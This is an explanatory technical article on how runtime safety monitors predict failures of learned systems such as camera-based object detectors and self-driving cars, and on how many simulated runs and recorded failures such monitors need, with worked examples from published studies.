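# Predicting the failures of learned systems from few examples, and how many examples a runtime safety monitor needs

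## What a behaviour model is and why examples of failure are scarce

A behaviour model is software that predicts how a machine-learned system will behave under current conditions, and in particular whether it is about to fail. A system is learned if at least one of its parts acquired its behaviour from training data instead of rules written by a programmer. Many self-driving cars are learned systems because they detect pedestrians and other vehicles with a neural network trained on recorded images. When the behaviour model's score for a coming failure exceeds the alarm threshold, a fallback mode takes over and the car slows down or stops. The behaviour model and its threshold together form a monitor, which runs alongside the learned system whenever that system is in use.

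A behaviour model learns from examples, and it needs examples of failure most. A system fit for the road rarely fails, and every simulated trial takes computing time, so engineers usually have few failures. They need to know how few are enough at each step, from the first simulation to the working alarm.

### A raindrop on the lens

*Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022), a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, describes an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each road user in images from a car's forward-facing camera. The detector found every car in a clear view of a street, but when Langford added a synthetic raindrop to the image, it missed the cars behind the drop. A second neural network, the behaviour model, took in the altered image, located the drop and predicted that detection would fail.

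Four numbers describe each of these raindrops: horizontal position, vertical position, radius (up to a third of the image width) and blur. A context is one setting of these four numbers, and a run is one trial of the learned system in one context. Langford's behaviour model first estimates the context from the image, then uses only that estimate to predict a category of behaviour, such as "expected object misdetection". It therefore makes the same prediction for two drops with the same estimated position, radius and blur, even if the street scenes behind them differ.

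The approach covers only conditions that somebody has thought of and can simulate. A behaviour model built from simulated raindrops gives no basis for predicting how the detector will behave in snow. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on managing such systems while they run, calls the conditions that can be simulated "known unknowns". For example, an engineer can describe and simulate fog but cannot say beforehand how a given bank of fog will affect the detector.

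### Unusual input and wrong output

Much of the research on monitors has instead focused on out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs that differ from the training data, because a network may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target for a safety monitor, which should catch incorrect predictions whether or not the input looks unusual. They propose out-of-model-scope detection, in which the monitor should reject the network's output when it differs from the truth and accept it when the two agree.

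A model can fail on an ordinary input and answer correctly on an unusual one. Langford added synthetic raindrops to small photographs of a car and a deer and gave them to an image classifier with 91% test accuracy. Some drops left the classifier's answer unchanged, while drops of another size or in another place made it wrong, and nobody could tell beforehand which drops would cause an error. An alarm that detected every raindrop would go off whether or not the classifier was wrong.

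An ordinary image may also cause an error. Langford's object detector found 88% of the objects present (its recall) in unaltered images from KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes recorded mostly in clear weather. For pedestrians and cyclists, recall was 70%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds for neural networks, notes that a classifier is rarely perfect even on the examples it learned from, so data that count as familiar by definition often include some examples that it misclassifies.

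Langford's own behaviour model partly shares this difficulty. Its training labels record how much recall the detector loses on images with a raindrop, compared with the same images without one. Misses in clear weather are part of the baseline and the model has no category for them, so it predicts only the harm done by the raindrop rather than every error.

In experiments on widely used image datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that very good out-of-distribution detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those results does not show which is best at catching errors. Out-of-distribution detection, the older goal, still has a practical advantage because a detector can in principle learn from ordinary training data alone, without any recorded failures. A monitor that predicts failure needs those records, so their scarcity becomes its main constraint.

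### The term "behaviour oracle" and the wider field

The raindrop work goes back to *Know What You Know*, a conference paper by Langford and Cheng (2021) that proposed a "behaviour oracle", a model that predicts and categorises how a learned component will respond to conditions outside its training. Langford's dissertation of the following year describes the method at length under the name Enlil, a framework that searches for contexts to simulate and then trains the behaviour model on those it keeps. "Behaviour oracle" and "behaviour model" mean the same thing here. The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. The analogy is loose, because a behaviour oracle has to judge from the input rather than from an existing output.

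Langford credits earlier work by Neil Walkinshaw and others, who inferred models of ordinary software components from their recorded inputs and outputs to test the components better. Langford and Cheng added a focus on neural networks under adverse conditions, and training examples chosen for their diversity.

Behaviour models are a small part of the large and varied field of monitoring machine learning systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies, of which 100 were formal publications and 36 were "gray" literature such as blogs and white papers. It sorted what people monitor into four categories: the data, the model's behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use. A monitor in this broad sense may be a program that checks for missing values, an engineer who periodically inspects the system, or an automatic test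 of whether predictions have become unfair to some group. The studies cover model performance and drift far more than responsible use.

Drift is a gradual change in the incoming data or in what the data imply. Many monitors track it because the correct answers are often unavailable once a system is in use, so nobody can measure the system's accuracy directly. Naveed and colleagues describe drift as a stand-in for accuracy, which engineers would rather measure. A behaviour model instead uses correct answers that are known before deployment. The engineer takes images in which people have already marked every car, adds a simulated raindrop, and counts how many cars the detector no longer detects. Each context requires its own simulation run.

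### What a hundred failures cost

Suppose that a learned system fails in 1% of runs when engineers draw the contexts at random from the conditions of use. This share is the failure rate. To collect 100 failures they should expect to need

100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 runs.

The expected number of runs needed is the number of failures wanted divided by the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 100 failures takes about 10,000 runs, though chance can move this by roughly 1,000 either way. A system ten times safer, with a failure rate of 0.1%, takes about 100,000 runs to produce as many failures. Small batches may contain no failures. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 random runs have a 37% chance of including none, and 300 runs have a 5% chance.

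How many hours this takes depends on the simulator. In one of Langford's experiments, on the speed controller of a 1:5-scale car, a search through about 2,500 simulated drives of 60 seconds each took around five hours. At that rate, 10,000 runs take about 20 hours and 100,000 take more than eight days. A physical car can only drive in real time, so 10,000 one-minute drives would take nearly a week of continuous driving, and the drives that went wrong could damage the car.

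Engineers can collect failures in fewer runs by simulating only the conditions they suspect of causing them. When Langford drew raindrops at random over KITTI images, about one drop in six seriously disrupted the detector. On images from the Waymo Open Dataset, another collection of driving scenes, with a detector trained on that collection, the figure was about one in 22. Suppose, for illustration, that a drop sits on the lens during a tenth of all driving. At the Waymo rate, raindrops would then cause failures in about 0.45% of random runs, and collecting 100 failures would take some 22,000 runs. Simulating only raindrops would cut this to about 2,200. However, the resulting collection no longer shows how often failures occur in use, so anyone who wants an error rate for the road has to correct for that.

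### Five counts that go by the name of "samples"

Papers on this subject often report how many "samples" a method needs, and the word can refer to at least five different counts.

- Runs simulated: every trial of the learned system, whatever came of it. This count usually determines the computing bill.
- Contexts archived: the contexts that a search keeps to train the behaviour model. The archive holds harmless contexts as well as harmful ones, and a search discards many of the contexts it tries.
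- Failures found: the runs in which the learned system did fail.
- Calibration failures: failures that engineers keep out of training and use only to set the alarm threshold.
- Images processed per context: the number of pictures on which the detector is tried with the same raindrop, so as to learn what that drop does on average.

The counts can differ widely within one experiment. For raindrops on Waymo images, Langford's search tried 481 contexts to archive 300, with 100 in each of three categories: the detector lost objects in general, lost mainly pedestrians, or coped. Langford projects that random (Monte Carlo) sampling would have needed 2,566 contexts to fill the same categories evenly. The detector also had to process a set of images for each context. If each set held 100 images, a round number chosen for illustration, the 481 contexts would mean 48,100 images. The count of calibration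 failures is zero, because Langford's behaviour model outputs a category directly and has no separately tuned threshold.

One could thus defensibly describe the same experiment as needing 100, 300, 481 or tens of thousands of samples, depending on what one counts. This ambiguity especially affects claims of efficiency. A method that trains well on 300 archived contexts may have simulated many times that number to find them, and a method that sets its threshold from 40 calibration failures needed other failures for training. From here on, we specify what each count refers to.

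### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A monitor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of failures for which no alarm sounded early enough for the fallback mode to help. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which an alarm sounded. The table gives invented counts for a monitor that watched 10,000 runs of a system with a failure rate of 1%.

| | Runs that ended in failure | Safe runs |
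|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | 90 | 495 |
| No alarm, or too late | 10 | 9,405 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 495 ÷ 9,900, or 5%. Both are shares of a column, so neither depends directly on how common failures are, but a passenger's experience does. Of the 585 alarms in the table, 90 came before a real failure, or about one in six or seven. If failures were ten times rarer and both rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 56 would be genuine, and most of the car's precautionary slowing would be unnecessary.

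Overall accuracy, the share of runs that the monitor judged correctly, is a poor substitute for the two rates. The monitor in the table is right in 9,495 of 10,000 runs, or about 95%. A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right more often, in 9,900 runs or 99%, even though its miss rate is 100%.

The columns also differ in how much evidence supports them. The miss rate is based on only the 100 runs that failed, so one more missed failure would raise it by a percentage point. The ten thousand runs give a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate, which one more false alarm would raise by only about a hundredth of a point.

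## Defining the failure and the warning time

Before engineers simulate anything, they have to decide what counts as a failure and how early an alarm must come. These decisions affect how many failures a given number of runs yields and how hard those failures are to predict.

### Choosing the conditions and their ranges

A simulator needs numbers, so engineers have to translate a description such as "heavy traffic" into specific values. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), a study of collision warnings for self-driving cars, describes how they do this. They start with a situation in words, such as a car cutting in on a highway, then list the quantities that can vary, such as the cars' speeds and starting positions, and give each a range. Each choice of values within these ranges is one context.

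Every added quantity multiplies the number of possible contexts. Langford's raindrop has four quantities, the junction in *EvoEye* has 10 and the highway has 20. Testing every combination of just three values per quantity would take 81 runs for the raindrop, 59,049 for the junction and about 3.5 billion for the highway.

The ranges also affect how often the system fails. Cheng and colleagues based their two situations on common types of crash and drew contexts at random. In training, the car crashed in 36 of 107 highway runs and 137 of 177 junction runs. Such ranges produce plenty of failures to learn from, but the 77% crash rate at the junction is not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

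On the road, the monitor must also detect which conditions apply. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant learned components, accounts for uncertainty about whether it is raining or dark. The simulator sets the radius of a raindrop exactly, but the behaviour model has to estimate it from the image and may get it wrong.

### Recall and the 1% line

Recall, the share of the objects present that the detector finds, takes no account of boxes that the detector draws around nothing.

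A monitor's errors are easy to confuse with the detector's, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) writes "FN" for an object the detector missed and "fn" for a detector error the monitor missed.

Langford's framework, Enlil, separates its three categories by the recall lost to the raindrop:

- recall over all objects falls by more than 5%;
- recall for pedestrians falls by more than 1%;
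- neither happens, and the detector copes.

The 1% line is hard to apply reliably. Suppose engineers try each drop on a set of images containing 400 pedestrians and take 1% to mean one percentage point, which puts the line at four lost pedestrians. A drop that hides 1.5% of pedestrians in the long run would hide six on average, but the number would vary by two or three from set to set. If the losses follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, about 29% of sets would show four or fewer, and the drop would wrongly fall within the line. A drop with a true loss of 0.75% would wrongly cross it in about 18% of sets.

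The 5% threshold leads to far fewer wrong labels. If the same images contain 2,000 objects of all kinds, the threshold is 100 lost objects. A drop with a true loss of 7.5% would hide about 150, give or take 12, so it would almost never get the wrong label.

Many contexts are also likely to lie near the 1% line, because most random raindrops have almost no effect. Wrong labels there blur the boundary, so the behaviour model needs more contexts to find it. Engineers can instead process more images per context. With 400 pedestrians per context, the 1% line is four lost pedestrians. Raising it to 100 would take images of 10,000 pedestrians, 25 times as many.

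### When a missed pedestrian leads to a collision

A fall in recall is a failure of one component, and many such failures never lead to a failure of the whole system, such as a collision. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance behind it. Missing a pedestrian is also harmless if the pedestrian is walking away from the road, if radar detects the person anyway, or if the camera system detects the person a few frames later, while there is still time to brake.

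An error is more dangerous when it lasts and affects what the vehicle does. In one of Sharifi and colleagues' experiments, a neural network steered a simulated aircraft along a runway by estimating its distance from the centreline. In many runs, the network's errors made the aircraft keep following an imaginary line more than 5 m to one side, as if that line were the centreline.

Cheng and colleagues point out that inconsistencies between a car's perception, prediction, planning and control can also cause a collision, even if no single input or model looks anomalous. A behaviour model of the object detector alone would give no warning of such a collision.

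Component failures are nevertheless much easier to collect. Engineers need only images with marked objects to find them, but to collect collisions they need a simulator in which the car's actions change what its camera records next. Collisions are also rarer. If one missed pedestrian in 50 led to a collision, engineers would need about 5,000 misses to obtain 100 collisions. However, a monitor trained on component failures will also raise alarms for harmless ones.

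### Measuring the margin to failure

Runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has broken a rule, as *CUBICS* notes. Signal temporal logic allows a finer measure. It is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it does not, and its size shows by how much.

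Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, apply this to a small simulated racing car in a corridor 1.5 m wide. The car must stay more than 0.3 m from every wall, now and for the next five time steps:

margin = smallest distance to a wall over that period − 0.3 m.

If the distances to the nearest wall are 0.70, 0.64, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.45 m, the margin is 0.41 − 0.30 = +0.11 m. If the smallest distance were 0.22 m, the margin would be −0.08 m, which is a violation. The formula takes the smallest distance because an "always" requirement is violated if it fails at any moment.

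Margins are especially useful when failures are few. Suppose 50 runs with larger and larger raindrops all end without a collision. Their pass-or-fail labels are all the same, so a model cannot learn from them where failure begins. If the margin shrinks from 2 m with the smallest drop to 0.3 m with the largest, the model can estimate how large a drop would cause a collision.

If the margins follow a normal distribution and 1% of them are negative, estimating the failure rate by counting failures takes nearly four times as many runs as estimating it from the average and spread of the margins, for the same precision. At a failure rate of 0.1%, counting takes about 15 times as many. This reduction in runs depends on the normal distribution being accurate in its far tail, where there are few runs to check it against.

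Margins help less when the outcome changes abruptly. A car may see a pedestrian and stop 3 m short, or fail to see the pedestrian and drive on, with no outcomes in between. A margin can also mislead when it combines requirements in different units. Lin and colleagues simulate a cart balancing a pole, which must stay within 12 degrees of vertical while the cart stays within 2.4 units of its starting point. Their margin is the smaller of the two remaining amounts. With the pole at 11.5 degrees and the cart 2.0 units out, the remaining amounts are 0.5 and 0.4, so the cart sets the margin even though the pole has used up more of its permitted range. Dividing each remaining amount by its limit removes this problem.

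### Forecasting the margin

Sharifi and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast a margin of this kind over the next few seconds. They reversed the sign, so a margin of zero or above means a violation. The inputs were the learned component's recent outputs, the recent margins and the context. For the aircraft, the context was the time of day, the cloud cover, and the starting position and heading. The method works without access to the inside of the component, which often comes from another company.

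The networks forecast a range of possible margins with their probabilities. The monitor raises an alarm if a chosen value from that range, either the median or a more pessimistic one, crosses the line at any point in the forecast. At the most cautious setting, the forecast probability of a margin worse than the chosen value is 0.5%.

The aircraft had to stay within 5 m of the centreline and within 5 degrees of its direction. Sharifi and colleagues simulated 1,996 contexts, each lasting about 200 seconds. For a second system, a lane-keeping car, they reused recordings from an earlier study, which gave 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds. The two datasets total about 111 hours of taxiing and 51 minutes of driving.

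The table gives results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, the best of the four networks at predicting violations three seconds ahead. Three seconds is roughly the time a person needs to take over a vehicle moving at 30 miles per hour. Each test case is a three-second window. The window counts were calculated from the study's miss counts and miss rates.

| Requirement | Test windows with a violation | Miss rate: median / most cautious | Share of alarms that were correct: median / most cautious |
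|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of centreline | about 48,600 | 1.5% / under 0.1% | 99% / 92% |
| Aircraft within 5 degrees | about 2,270 | 38% / 7% | 80% / 31% |
| Car within 5 m of centreline | about 150 | 37% / 1.5% | 88% / 61% |

With the median forecast, the monitor missed more than a third of the violations in the two tasks that had fewer. The cautious setting caught most of these, but more than two-thirds of its heading alarms were false. Sharifi and colleagues conclude that a large and diverse collection of violations is crucial. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the number of failures.

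The first row probably makes the method look better than it is. An aircraft that follows the wrong line stays more than 5 m out, and the monitor sees its recent margins, so simply repeating the last value would often give the right answer. The test windows also came from the final part of the same runs whose earlier parts trained the networks, so they don't show how well the forecasts work in a new context. The windows are not independent examples either, since the car's 150 came from about 59 episodes.

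Later work has studied collisions in traffic and used separate test runs. Cheng and colleagues monitored Apollo, a complete driving system from Baidu, in simulation. Their monitor reads the messages that pass between the system's parts and scores the risk of a collision within three seconds. They chose a threshold meant to raise an alarm in 5% of safe frames. At that threshold, the monitor warned of all 25 collisions in the highway test, a median of 4.2 seconds in advance, and of 98 of the 99 at the junction, a median of 2.8 seconds in advance.

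These results look weaker when counted by run instead of by frame. The study's precision figure implies that the monitor also raised at least one alarm in about 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended safely. A highway run has over 400 frames, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame produces a false alarm in most runs. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of safe frames, the monitor caught 21 of the 25 collisions but still raised an alarm in about 30 of the 50 safe runs. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless engineers state whether it is per frame or per run.

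Lin and colleagues also forecast margins, and adjust their forecasts when conditions become unfamiliar.

### How much warning is enough

The warning time depends on what the fallback mode has to do. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.2 seconds without braking. If the alarm and brakes take another half second to act, the car needs at least 1.7 seconds' warning to avoid a stationary obstacle. Some systems need much less. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) specifies 0.25 seconds.

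The required warning time can greatly change a monitor's measured miss rate. In Cheng and colleagues' junction test, a simple rule based on the estimated time to collision detected all 99 collisions, but typically only 1.1 seconds before impact. If an alarm must come at least 1.7 seconds before impact to count, at least half of those detections become misses.

Langford's raindrop monitor judges only the current image, so the warning time is whatever remains before the missed object becomes a danger.

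A longer warning time makes prediction harder because small uncertainties have more time to grow. For example, a monitor may have exact measurements of another car's position and speed, but no way to tell whether its driver will accelerate or brake by up to 1 m/s². The predicted position could then be off by up to half the acceleration times the square of the time, which is 4.5 m after three seconds and 72 m after 12.

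Sharifi and colleagues compared these two horizons on the taxiing aircraft. For distance from the centreline, all four networks missed a larger share of violations at 12 seconds than at three. The heading results were mixed, and one network, DeepAR, missed a smaller share at 12 seconds. A longer window is more likely to contain a violation, which makes the two horizons harder to compare. On a combined score that gave most weight to misses, the best result at 12 seconds was below the best at three.

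Longer warnings also require longer recordings. A run that fails after eight seconds contains no example of how the system behaves 12 seconds before a failure. Forecasting 12 seconds ahead from 12 seconds of history requires 24 seconds of unbroken recording, which is longer than the average driving episode. Sharifi and colleagues tested the longer horizon only on the aircraft.

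## Choosing which runs to simulate

Once engineers have defined the failure and given each condition a range, the simplest way to choose runs is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws every context at random from those ranges. It needs no preparation, and if the draws match how often conditions occur in use, the share of runs that fail directly estimates the failure rate. However, a behaviour model needs enough examples of each outcome, and random sampling produces few examples of rare ones.

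### Why random sampling wastes runs

Langford drew synthetic lens flares at random over Waymo images. For every flare that made the detector lose objects in general, about seven made it lose mainly pedestrians and 55 did no serious harm. At those proportions, an archive of 300 random flares holds about five of the first kind, 33 of the second and 262 of the third. Seven numbers describe each flare, including the position of the light and the width of its halo, so five examples give very little information about which flares cause the worst outcome, a general loss of objects.

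Engineers who want 100 contexts in each category have to keep sampling until the rarest category is full. The categories occur in a ratio of 1:7:55, so the rarest makes up 1 in 63 contexts, and filling it takes about 6,300 runs. By then the other two categories hold about 700 and 5,500 contexts, and 6,000 of the 6,300 runs are surplus. Langford projects 6,667 runs, which corresponds to a share of 1.5% instead of 1.6%. The difference may be because Langford averaged results over several trials.

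### Enlil's search, step by step

Langford's framework, Enlil, replaces random draws with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly varies the better ones. Enlil builds a separate archive for each category. The search for raindrops that hide mainly pedestrians works as follows.

1. Enlil draws a first population of raindrops at random.
2. It selects some drops as parents and recombines them, for example by joining the position of one to the radius and blur of another. It then mutates the results by changing some of the numbers at random.
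3. It measures how much each new drop lowers the detector's recall on a set of images.
4. It removes every drop whose effect falls outside the target category, so that these drops have no offspring.
5. It scores the remaining drops by novelty, adds those above a threshold to the archive, and trims the archive if it has grown too large.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of generations. The novelty score is the mean distance from a candidate to its *k* nearest neighbours in the archive:

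novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ k,

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest archived context, d₂ the distance to the second nearest, and so on. Each distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the summed squared differences, and it covers both the numbers that describe the context and the detector's measured behaviour. With *k* = 3, a drop at distances 0.05, 0.06 and 0.40 from its nearest neighbours scores 0.17. A drop at distances 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 scores 0.35 and ranks higher, because the archive holds nothing much like it.

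This method is called novelty search. A search that only maximized the fall in recall could return a hundred near-copies of one large raindrop in the middle of the image. Langford found that, for raindrops, the number of neurons activated in a network had no correlation with failure, although some testing tools search for inputs that maximize it.

The distance between two runs depends on how each quantity is scaled. A raindrop's horizontal position can vary over the whole image width, but its blur varies only from 3% to 6% of that width. If engineers leave both as fractions of the width, position can add up to 1 to the distance and blur at most 0.03, so the search treats a sharp drop and a blurred one in the same place as near-duplicates. Rescaling every quantity to the same range avoids this.

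The search also needs an initial example of the target category, since only drops in that category have offspring. A random population of 100 has a 78% chance of containing at least one if the category's share is 1.5%, but only about a 1% chance if the share is 0.01%. For failures that rare, engineers would first have to narrow the ranges or use a margin to guide the search towards the failure.

### How much the search saves

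Langford ran the search on four weather conditions and two image collections, with archives of 300, 600 and 1,200 contexts split equally among the three categories. The table compares the number of candidates Enlil tried with the number of random draws Langford projected for an equally balanced archive. The ratios give the random outcomes in this order: objects lost in general, mainly pedestrians lost, detector copes. The savings were calculated from Langford's counts.

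| Condition | Ratio in random draws | Enlil, archive of 300 | Random, archive of 300 | Saving at 300 | Saving at 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 12 : 1 : 4 | 574 | 1,250 | 2.2 times | 9.0 times |
| KITTI, lens flare | 1 : 1 : 15 | 500 | 1,810 | 3.6 times | 4.4 times |
| KITTI, raindrop | 1 : 1 : 4 | 438 | 703 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| KITTI, rainfall | 22 : 1 : 1 | 610 | 2,457 | 4.0 times | 5.4 times |
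| Waymo, fog | 4 : 2 : 1 | 528 | 711 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Waymo, lens flare | 1 : 7 : 55 | 482 | 6,667 | 13.8 times | 17.2 times |
| Waymo, raindrop | 1 : 4 : 17 | 481 | 2,566 | 5.3 times | 5.7 times |
| Waymo, rainfall | 8 : 1 : 1 | 533 | 1,087 | 2.0 times | 3.0 times |

How much Enlil reduces the number of simulations depends mainly on how rare the rarest category is. Random sampling needs more candidates as that category becomes rarer, while Enlil needs between 438 and 610 to archive 300 contexts. The rarest category can be a harmless one. In KITTI rainfall, 22 of every 24 random contexts made the detector lose objects in general, and harmless rain was as hard to find as rain that hid mainly pedestrians. A behaviour model also needs harmless examples to learn where failure begins.

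Enlil's advantage over random sampling also depends on archive size. For lens flare on Waymo, Enlil discarded 182 candidates at the smallest archive size, 197 at the middle size and 209 at the largest. The search therefore seems to need a roughly fixed number of extra candidates to get started, and these make up a smaller share of the total when the archive is large. If that number stayed near 180 for an archive of only 30, Enlil would need about 210 candidates, compared with about 630 random draws. Random sampling would then need only three times as many candidates as Enlil, instead of the 14 to 17 times in the table.

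The KITTI fog results need some caution. The observed ratio matches the projection fairly closely for most conditions, but for KITTI fog at 1,200 contexts it was 19:1:6, which implies 10,400 random draws, compared with Langford's projection of 15,285. Using the lower figure reduces the saving from about nine times to about six.

Novelty search can take longer than random sampling even when it needs fewer runs. Langford reports that each trial with Enlil took about an hour longer than random sampling on a single workstation. The comparison was presumably with a random archive of the same size, because the balanced random archives are only projections. If the search adds a full hour, the 6,185 runs it saves for lens flare on Waymo make up for that time when each run takes more than about 0.6 seconds. For fog on Waymo, it saves only 183 runs, so each run would have to take more than about 20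 seconds. Novelty search therefore suits slow simulators and rare outcomes, while random sampling may be good enough when runs are quick and no category is scarce.

### Fitting a surrogate to choose the next run

Enlil uses each result to decide which contexts have offspring, but it doesn't model overall where failures lie. The alternative is to use a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a run's outcome from its context with little compute. Engineers fit it to the runs so far, use it to choose the next run, and refit it with the new result.

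In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied this idea to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. Each context consisted of the angle of the approach, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A flight simulator drew the image, and a run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. Moss and colleagues also specified how likely each context was in use, with most approaches close to 3 degrees and short distances more likely than long ones.

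The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every context a predicted value and an uncertainty. The uncertainty grows with distance from the contexts already tried. A logistic function turns the predicted value into a probability of failure. In each round, the method chooses three new runs, each by a different rule.

- Exploration chooses the context where the surrogate is most uncertain.
- Boundary refinement looks for contexts where failure and success are about equally likely. If *f* is the predicted probability of failure, the rule favours a high value of *f* × (1 − *f*), which is 0.25 when *f* is 0.5 and only 0.09 when *f* is 0.9. It adds a small bonus for uncertainty.
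- Failure sampling draws a context at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, with likelier contexts drawn more often.

The first two rules also favour contexts that are likely to occur in use, but this preference fades over the rounds, so the search eventually covers unusual approaches too.

Moss and colleagues found 571 failures in 999 runs, carried out over 333 rounds. They estimated the failure rate at 0.58%, so 999 random runs would have produced about six failures, and finding 571 would have taken around 98,000 random runs.

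To estimate the failure rate from runs chosen in this way, Moss and colleagues laid a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two quantities and added up the likelihoods of all points where the surrogate predicts failure. They then divided by the total likelihood of the grid:

failure rate ≈ likelihood of points with predicted failure ÷ likelihood of all points.

The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. It is based on the surrogate's predictions at 250,000 points, fewer than a thousand of which were tested in the simulator, and nobody knows the detector's true failure rate. Moss and colleagues therefore also tried the method on three artificial problems with known failure rates. After 999 runs, the estimates were within 1% of the true rates. When they fitted the same surrogate to runs spread evenly or at random, the errors on two of the problems were between 17% and 58%. On the third, one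 of the evenly spread designs did almost as well as their method.

They also tested what each rule contributes, on a problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs. With failure sampling alone, 71% of the runs failed, but the estimated failure rate was off by 22%. With boundary refinement alone, the estimate was off by 94%, because without exploration the runs can concentrate on one region and neglect the other. With exploration alone, the estimate was off by 4%, but only 4% of the runs failed, too few to train a behaviour model. With all three rules, 30% of the runs failed and the error was under 4%.

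#### Surrogates with more than two inputs

The runway problem is small, but a grid with 500 steps for each of a raindrop's four numbers has 62.5 billion points, so engineers would have to sample from it instead of checking every point. The time to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes each fit take about eight times as long.

*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of surrogate on driving scenarios with 5 to 20 inputs. The choice of test cases affected prediction quality more than the kind of surrogate did. Bayesian neural networks, which attach uncertainty to a network's predictions, benefited from large amounts of data and could model the most complex scenarios. Gaussian processes were less flexible but more reliable.

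Their paper gives an example of that lack of flexibility. When another car cuts in ahead, shrinking the gap from 10 seconds to 8 hardly matters, but shrinking it from 3 seconds to 1 matters a great deal. A standard Gaussian process assumes that the outcome varies about equally fast everywhere, so it treats the two changes alike. It may then underestimate the uncertainty in the range where collisions begin.

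A surrogate predicts failure from the context, as does the second step of Langford's behaviour model. So engineers could in principle keep the surrogate after the search and add only the part that estimates the context from the image. Langford compared Enlil only with random sampling, so the results do not show whether a surrogate would fill the same archives in fewer runs.

#### Finding violations quickly

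Surrogates save the most time when a run takes minutes. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in a detailed simulator where one scenario took 5 to 10 minutes. Its method, SAMOTA, searches for scenarios in which the car breaks any of six safety requirements, such as avoiding pedestrians and obeying traffic lights. SAMOTA evolves scenarios much as Enlil does, but scores most of them with surrogates. It simulates only the scenarios with the worst predicted outcomes and those for which the surrogates' predictions differ most.

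In two hours, SAMOTA went through more than 800 generations, while two established search methods without surrogates completed about five. SAMOTA was significantly better at finding violations than random search and both of these methods, which were not significantly better than random search. Ul Haq and colleagues also tried starting SAMOTA with a database of scenarios already simulated. This helped during the first hour but made no significant difference by the end. A database of 587 scenarios, the size they report for an earlier experiment, would have taken between 49 and 98 hours to simulate one at a time, so starting with a database is only worthwhile if the results already exist.

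SAMOTA has a different goal from Enlil. Once it has found a violation of a requirement, it stops searching for more violations of that requirement and spends the remaining time on the others. This suits a test team, which needs to know that a fault exists, but a behaviour model trained on the resulting runs would have only a handful of examples of each failure.

### When labels cost more than runs

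So far the computer has labelled every run by counting lost objects or detecting a collision, but identifying some failures requires human judgement. A delivery drone may reach its destination without touching anything and still pass too close to a pedestrian. What counts as too close may depend on the wind, the visibility and the number of people around. The simulator can produce thousands of such flights, but having people assess them is expensive.

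*Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing* (Chia, Kang and Timperley, 2025) proposes asking people only about the flights that are hard to classify. An oracle, in software testing, judges a completed flight rather than predicting a failure, but its labels could still be used to train a behaviour model.

A program first groups the recorded flights without using labels and derives provisional rules, such as a speed limit. It then selects flights near the edge of a rule. If the rules are in signal temporal logic, these flights have robustness values near zero. A person judges them, and the program adjusts its rules or simulates more flights of that kind. If the person says that a drone should never exceed 15 km/h, the program adds that limit as a new rule.

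At two minutes per flight, judging only 300 borderline flights instead of all 10,000 would take 10 hours instead of 333. But Chia and colleagues present a concept without results, and they have not yet measured how many labels it needs for a given accuracy.

The selection also works only if the provisional rules are roughly right. If the recordings leave out the time of day, for example, the program cannot learn that drones should fly more slowly at night. A fast night flight may then fall well within the daytime limit, so nobody would be asked to review it. Chia and colleagues suggest also asking people about flights that fit no group, and adding a small random sample would be a further check. People can also disagree about labels, and the proposal leaves open how to resolve those conflicts.

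### Correcting for the failure rate

Balanced archives help a behaviour model learn what failure looks like. But if half the training cases are failures, the model predicts failure probabilities that are too high for the road, where failures are rarer.

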